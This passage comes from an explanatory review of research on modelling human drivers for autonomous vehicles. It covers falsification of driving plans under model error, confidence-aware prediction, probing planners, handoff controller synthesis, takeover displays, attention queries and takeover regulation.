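The researchers applied the method to two simulated manoeuvres that were safe if the human followed the learned model. Each search took about a quarter of a second.

| Manoeuvre | Riskier encounter, no collision | Example of a collision | Collision threshold |
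|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.11 |
| Crossing an intersection | δ = 0.015 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 |

The intersection plan tolerates less than a quarter of the error that the lane-change plan does. When the error bound exceeds a threshold, at least one reward function within the bound leads to a collision, though other drivers whose rewards differ just as much may still drive safely.

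### How large is the model's error?

The thresholds mean little without an estimate of δ for real people. Sadigh and colleagues obtained one from preference queries, in which a person chooses between trajectories A and B. Let Δ be the true reward of a trajectory minus its learned reward. If she prefers A, then

Δ_A − Δ_B > R_H(B) − R_H(A)

The right-hand side is known, so each answer gives an upper or lower bound on the difference between the two errors. For instance, if the model scores B higher by 0.3 and she still chooses A, the errors differ by more than 0.3.

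The algorithm sorts these numbers and estimates the probability that the difference lies below each one. This probability cannot fall as the numbers rise, so where the answers imply a fall, the algorithm pools neighbouring queries and uses the share of "below" answers in the pool. The designers then use the estimated distribution of errors to choose a δ large enough to cover most of them.

From 100 queries, the researchers chose δ = 0.1. At that value, the lane change narrowly passes and the intersection crossing fails. They give the "confidence level" as ε = 0.74, although they had defined ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence. If they meant 74% confidence, about a quarter of comparisons could still involve a larger error, but if ε is the tolerated error, about three-quarters could.

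The estimate has further weaknesses. It assumes that people answer consistently and that errors are independent from one trajectory to another. A person's answers show which driving she prefers to see, which Sadigh and colleagues admit may differ from how she drives. A bound that holds for most comparisons may not hold for the trajectory the search finds, because the search looks for the worst case.

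### When the search finds no collision

A collision found by the search is a counterexample, at least within the simulator. Finding no collision would prove the plan safe only if δ covered every trajectory and the solver had found the worst possible actions, which it is not certain to do. As δ grows, the worst outcome for the car can only stay the same or get worse, because every action allowed before is still allowed. Yet the researchers' graph for the intersection has bumps, which they suspect come from the solver stopping at local optima.

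Each result also covers only one starting situation and one short plan. In the formal problem, the car follows that plan to the end, so the search may find a collision that a car replanning at every step would avoid. It may also miss a collision that happens after the plan ends. The method is therefore better at finding fragile plans than at certifying that a plan is safe.

### Losing confidence in the model during an encounter

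Falsification takes place before the car meets anyone. Another method from the project lets a robot notice that its model is failing while it moves. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied it to a small drone flying near a walking person. The Bajcsy here is Andrea Bajcsy, who shared the first authorship with Jaime Fisac. The model of human choice gains one parameter, β:

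P(u_H | x_H; β, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q_H(x_H, u_H; θ))

Q_H is the total reward the person can obtain if she takes action u_H now and acts optimally afterwards. The model assigns equal probability to all actions when β is zero, and almost all the probability to the best action when β is large. Other researchers had interpreted β as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and Bajcsy treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. A person who swerves for no apparent reason may be avoiding something the robot cannot see.

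The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule. In the braking example, if β = 3 and β = 0 are equally likely at first, the model predicts a 73% chance that the driver brakes. If she keeps her speed, the probability of β = 3 drops from 50% to 9%, and the predicted chance of braking next time drops to 54%. Between observations, the belief also drifts slowly back towards equal probabilities, so old evidence counts for less. The probing method treats θ as fixed and has no such mechanism.

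The drone's planner turns these predictions into probabilities of where the person will be, and rejects any point on its route with a collision probability above 1%. It adds a margin for the farthest the drone can stray from its planned path.

For the main test, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with fixed low and high confidence:

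- When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three methods performed similarly.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. It kept further away than the other two and also arrived sooner.
- When people headed for an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

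The replayed walkers could not react to the drone, and the model assumes that people do not react. That is reasonable for a small drone that should stay out of the way, but it leaves out the interaction that the driving planner depends on. The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so the chance of a collision at some point along the route can be higher. The researchers acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to compensate.

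Project slides by Seshia describe the principle as using human models "not as Ground Truth, but to Inform Confidence in Predictions". Such a method needs no bound δ, but it can react only after a person has done something unexpected, which may be too late at highway speed. Falsification can reveal the danger beforehand but cannot identify which driver the car has met. The two methods would work well together. Fisac and Bajcsy show how to hold a joint belief over β and θ, with distracted, cautious and aggressive drivers as an example. A probing car could then conclude that a driver fits none of its types. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) develops the idea with two levels of confidence and a small probability, at each step, that the belief resets to its starting value.

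### Newer methods for probing

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares two ways recent planners handle the value of information. An explicit method adds a reward for information gain, as Sadigh did. An implicit method plans over a tree of possible futures and updates its belief along each branch, so a probe is worthwhile only if the knowledge improves later driving. The implicit method is closer to solving the POMDP. In one episode from *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car on a ramp accelerates after 0.8 seconds to see whether the driver on the main road is cautious or aggressive. The driver yields, and the planner's belief settles on "cautious".

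In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) keep the explicit reward but add a limit on risk. They also replace the two types with a two-level belief. The upper level holds intentions, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and the lower level holds ways of carrying them out, such as braking gently or suddenly. The car chooses actions that reduce the entropy of this belief, but only if the average cost of the worst simulated outcomes stays below a threshold. In simulated merges and intersections, the method succeeded more often and finished sooner than existing methods.

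Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, address the question of when to stop. Their planner describes the driver by a single number θ and computes a "clarity" score from the variance of its estimate:

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

The planner penalises low clarity, which encourages probing, and the penalty shrinks as the estimate becomes more certain. The required safety margin grows with the variance of the estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra driving cost the planner accepts to gain information is at most λ · (1 − clarity), plus any solver error. Across 5,000 simulations, the car succeeded in 94.6% of merges and collided in 1.2%, and it succeeded in 93.2% of intersection crossings and collided in 1.4%. These were the best results among the methods compared.

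The safety margin is reliable only if the variance used to set it is accurate. Wang and colleagues still assume that θ stays fixed during the encounter, so the filter's variance never rises, even when the driver starts to behave in ways that do not fit the model. The car could then reduce its margin when it should increase it. Confidence-aware prediction guards against this error because unexpected behaviour lowers β.

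These newer results come from simulated drivers, so they depend on how realistic those drivers are. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares eight models of human driving on a simulated three-lane highway and distinguishes how well a model imitates people from how useful it is for training a robot. Two of the eight, the Gipps and Krauß models, never crashed. Simulations with only such drivers would be a poor test of how a probing car responds to a person who fails to brake.

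## Driver attention and the handoff of control inside the car

A driver may have been watching a film for several minutes when her partly automated car asks her to take over. Before she can steer safely, she has to notice the warning, look up, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. *Towards Trustworthy Automation* (Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2016) cites research that recommends allowing five to eight seconds for this. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 150 to 240 metres in that time. The paper also cites a finding that drivers given less notice react faster but take over less well.

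The car therefore has to alert the driver before the driver needs to take over. To prove that it will, designers have to specify what counts as a failure, how much time the driver needs to respond, and what the car must do in the meantime.

### Building a controller that asks in time

In controller synthesis, engineers write down requirements, and an algorithm either constructs a controller that meets them or shows that none exists. Two years before VeHICaL began, Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, extended this to cars that sometimes need a human. They started from a 2013 definition by the US road safety regulator, under which the driver may stop watching the road but must be available to take over after a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". They derived four criteria from it:

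- Monitoring: the car decides whether to alert the driver from what has happened so far, not from predictions.
- Minimal intervention: it asks for help only when necessary.
- Prescience: it alerts her at least T time steps before a possible failure, where T is the time she needs to respond.
- Conditional correctness: it meets its requirements until the alert and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

The driver can take over at any time, and her inputs always override the car's. Li and colleagues considered it unsafe to let the car override the driver because designers cannot fully model the car's surroundings.

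The requirements use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For example, G(p → F q) means that whenever p happens, q happens at that moment or later. The overall requirement has the form "assumptions → guarantees", which means that if the other cars behave as assumed, the controller must keep its guarantees.

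The algorithm models this as a game between the controller and its environment, which includes the other cars. If the controller can win whatever the environment does, no human is needed. Otherwise the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of choosing its moves that forces a violation. In Li's main example, a car has to keep another car in sight, and a third car can prevent this by moving between them and blocking the view.

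### Choosing when to alert the driver

A counterstrategy graph shows all the ways such a game can unfold. Each node is a situation, and each edge is a move by the environment together with a permitted response by the controller. The controller fails on every path, either because it runs out of permitted responses or because it loops forever without achieving something it must.

Removing enough edges would leave no path from the start to a failure. The car cannot stop another driver from making a move, but it can detect the move and alert its own driver. The algorithm therefore builds an automatic controller that works as long as certain moves do not occur, and a monitor that alerts the driver when one of them occurs.

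To select these moves, the algorithm gives each edge a weight:

weight = p · d / c

Here d is the number of steps from the edge's starting node to the nearest failure, c is the number of moves open to the environment there, and p is a penalty set by the designer. An earlier alert has a larger d and a higher weight because the human has to drive for longer. A larger c lowers the weight because Li and colleagues assume the environment picks its moves at random, which makes any particular harmful move less likely. Edges that lead straight to failure have a weight of 1.

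In this invented example, the driver needs three steps to take over and p is 0.1. A van can come up on either side of the car, cut in, brake and finally block the road.

| Van's move | Steps to failure before the move | Possible moves | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes up on the left | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Comes up on the right | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Cuts in from the left | 3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Cuts in from the right | 3 | 5 | 0.06 |
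| Brakes | 2 | – | too late |
| Blocks the road | 1 | – | too late |

The alerts have to cover both routes to failure. On the left, alerting the driver when the van comes up has a lower weight (0.10) than alerting when it cuts in (0.15). On the right, waiting until the van cuts in has the lower weight (0.06). The total is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for two early alerts and 0.21 for two late ones. In larger graphs, where many routes share edges, a standard minimum-cut algorithm finds the set of alerts with the lowest total weight.

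### What the guarantee leaves to the driver

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm produces either a fully automatic controller or one that meets all four criteria. They assume that the car starts at least T steps from any failure and that the counterstrategy is the fastest one available to the environment. The move that triggers the alert counts as one of the T steps, so in the example only two remain after the van cuts in from the right.

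"Minimal intervention" here means that the algorithm minimises the sum of the weights. That sum counts every alert condition in full, even one that traffic rarely reaches, so minimising it is not the same as minimising how often a driver would hear an alert.

The proof assumes that the driver takes over in time, so it does not cover a driver who has fallen asleep. It allows her to do anything once she has control, and it does not assess how well she performs.

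The choice of T is equally important. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, which would be two to five steps if each step lasted half a second. But those figures are for people who are already driving, and the five to eight seconds recommended for a takeover would require a T of 10 to 16. The published car-following example uses T = 1, and all three of its alert conditions concern the first move from the starting position. It shows that the algorithm works, but not that a driver would go long without an alert. The algorithm is also hard to apply to larger problems because the program has to list every node of the graph.

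### When the requirements conflict

Sometimes no controller can meet all the requirements its designers set. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding and fixing such conflicts. Signal temporal logic can express requirements with numbers and deadlines, such as keeping a speed above 0.5 from 0.2 seconds onwards. The method translates the requirements into an optimisation problem. If the problem has no solution, a solver finds a set of constraints that conflict but would be compatible if any one of them were dropped. The algorithm then looks for the smallest change to the numbers that makes the whole problem solvable.

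In one of Sadigh's examples, two cars approach an intersection. They must never both be inside a box around its centre, and the controlled car must keep its acceleration between 1.5 and 2.5. These requirements conflict, and the algorithm can resolve the conflict by lowering the minimum acceleration to 0.68 or by shrinking the box. Both repairs are mathematically valid, but the second reduces a safety margin, so an engineer still has to choose between them. Sadigh suggests that diagnosing conflicts in this way could also help designers decide when a car should hand over to a human.

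### What to show the driver

A timely alert is of little use if the driver cannot tell what it is about. Rezvani and colleagues (2016) tested what the car should display. They distinguished internal awareness, the car's confidence in its ability to handle the situation, from external awareness, its knowledge of what is unusual on the road. The project's publication records list the study under the VeHICaL award, although the paper acknowledges other grants. The records also list a follow-up by Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy (2017), *Optimizing the Information-Performance Tradeoff between Humans and Autonomy*.

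Ten licensed drivers aged 18 to 61 watched videos in a car simulator while the automation drove for three to five minutes at a time. Five seconds before each handoff, the car beeped and showed a countdown. Handoffs happened because the automated route ended, a stationary obstacle such as roadworks lay ahead, or another car behaved unpredictably. With an obstacle ahead, the driver received control two seconds before reaching it.

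Each person tried five displays, with six handoffs for each. The basic display showed the speed, who was driving and the countdown. The other four added one of the following:

- a smiling, neutral or frowning face to indicate the car's confidence;
- a general hazard symbol at the location of the problem;
- a specific symbol, for example for roadworks;
- both the specific symbol and the face.

The specific symbol worked best overall. With it, drivers spent the least time searching for the problem and, except when the hazard was a moving car, stayed closest to the path of an undistracted expert. Adding the face made the search slightly longer, which the researchers attribute to clutter. With the face alone, drivers braked and accelerated more when dealing with an unpredictable car.

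Rezvani and colleagues conclude that showing the car's uncertainty had an adverse effect, but the evidence is mixed because their overall ranking puts the face above the basic display. They also report no significance tests, and ten people are too few to establish small differences between five displays.

Drivers trusted the car more when it seemed aware of its surroundings. But they also paid the most attention to the videos when they had one of the three displays that showed hazards, and the researchers think this was because drivers trusted those displays more. A display that improves takeovers could therefore make drivers less watchful beforehand, which is a problem if the car misses a hazard. That never happened in this study because the simulated car always detected the reason for the handoff.

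### Asking the driver to identify an object

Cars often need help because they cannot identify an object. *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs* (Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a perception hand-off, in which the car keeps driving and prompts the person only to identify the object, such as a partly hidden sign. VeHICaL partly funded the work.

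The car can ask the driver two kinds of question. An environment query is a real request for help. An attention query asks about something the car has already recognised, in order to measure or raise the driver's attention. This resembles nudging towards another car to see how its driver reacts, except that Pant's model allows attention to change over time.

The model is a POMDP whose state combines the driver's attention (low or high) with a timer. The timer is 0 when there is no query. It counts up from 1 during an attention query and down from −1 during an environment query, then resets when the driver answers or the deadline passes. With a four-second deadline divided into three intervals, the timer has seven values and the model has 14 states. An environment query always replaces an attention query on the screen.

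After each step, the car updates its belief b from the driver's response o, which can be a correct answer, a wrong answer or none:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a, o) · b(s)

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and O is the probability of the response. T also depends on the response because an answer resets the timer.

Suppose the car is 50% sure that the driver is attentive and asks her an attention query. In this invented example, the query makes an inattentive driver attentive with probability 0.6, and an attentive driver stays attentive with probability 0.9. The query influences the driver, so the probability that she is attentive rises to 75% before she answers. Attentive drivers give a quick, correct answer with probability 0.6, and inattentive drivers do so with probability 0.2. If she gives such an answer, it is evidence that she is attentive,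 and the probability rises to 90%.

### The web study

Because of the pandemic, Pant and colleagues ran their experiment as a ten-minute online game, and they got usable data from 39 of 56 participants. The players watched a car drive itself along a straight road, where a new object appeared every ten seconds. When the car asked what an object was, they had four seconds to press the right key. For part of the game they also had to solve arithmetic problems. Every third object came with an environment query. An attention query came ten seconds before it, 20 seconds before it or not at all.

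The arithmetic slowed the average response by 364 ms, from 1,807 to 2,171 ms, and cut correct answers from 96.6% to 89.4%. Among distracted players, an attention query 10 seconds earlier sped up the response by 154 ms, or 7%. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 4.6 metres in that time. A query 20 seconds earlier had no significant effect, and attention queries did not significantly improve correctness.

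The conference paper calls the 154 ms gain a large effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread between people) of 0.67. In their longer technical report, Pant and colleagues give a d of 0.27, a small effect, which is consistent with the averages and standard deviations they publish.

The queries may also have slowed undistracted players. Averaged over the distracted and undistracted parts of the game, responses were 11 ms slower with a recent attention query than without one. If both parts count equally, undistracted players must have been about 175 ms slower after a query. Pant and colleagues report no significant effect in that condition, but the figures are a reason to test whether unnecessary queries distract attentive drivers.

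### Learning when to ask

The researchers fitted the model to the players' responses with the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden attention levels from the current probabilities and adjusting the probabilities to make the recorded responses more likely. They chose starting values in which inattentive people answer more slowly and less accurately, and in which queries raise attention. They did not measure attention directly, for instance by tracking the players' eyes, so "high attention" in the fitted model means a tendency to answer quickly and correctly. The model fitted the data better than models with random probabilities, but that is a weak test.

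They then computed a policy for asking attention queries. The policy earns up to 1 point for a correct answer to an environment query, with less for slower answers. It loses 0.01 points for each attention query but regains them if the answer is correct. The table shows the results of 100 simulated runs per policy.

| Policy | Correct answers to environment queries | Average response (intervals of 1.33 s) | Attention queries per environment query |
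|---|---|---|---|
| No attention queries | 92.8% | 1.57 | 0 |
| Random | 95.4% | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Ask when attention is probably low | 95.9% | 1.54 | 2.90 |
| Learned policy | 98.2% | 1.56 | 0.83 |

The learned policy performed best and asked fewer questions than any other policy except the one that never asked. But the simulation used the fitted model in place of a human, so it could not reveal errors in the model. The simulated results also differ from those of the real players. In the simulation, the learned policy raised correctness by 5.4 percentage points and saved only about 13 ms per answer, while in the web study, attention queries made distracted people faster but not significantly more accurate. Pant and colleagues think more flexible timing might improve accuracy too, and planned another study to test the policy on people.

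The model also omits alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore frequent alerts. In a separate survey question, 45 of 56 people said they would accept non-critical questions if these helped them respond better in a critical situation. They supported a system that works, but their answers don't show how they would feel after an hour of being questioned.

### Takeover rules

Regulators have addressed some of the same questions. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems that let the driver stop watching the road. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, a case Li's proof leaves out, the car must bring itself to a stop. It must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond first, which is twice the notice in Rezvani's study and would mean a T of 20 with half-second steps.

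The same regulation requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two indicators from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. These can show that the driver is awake and seated, but not whether she would recognise a half-hidden sign within four seconds, which is closer to what Pant's attention queries are meant to measure.
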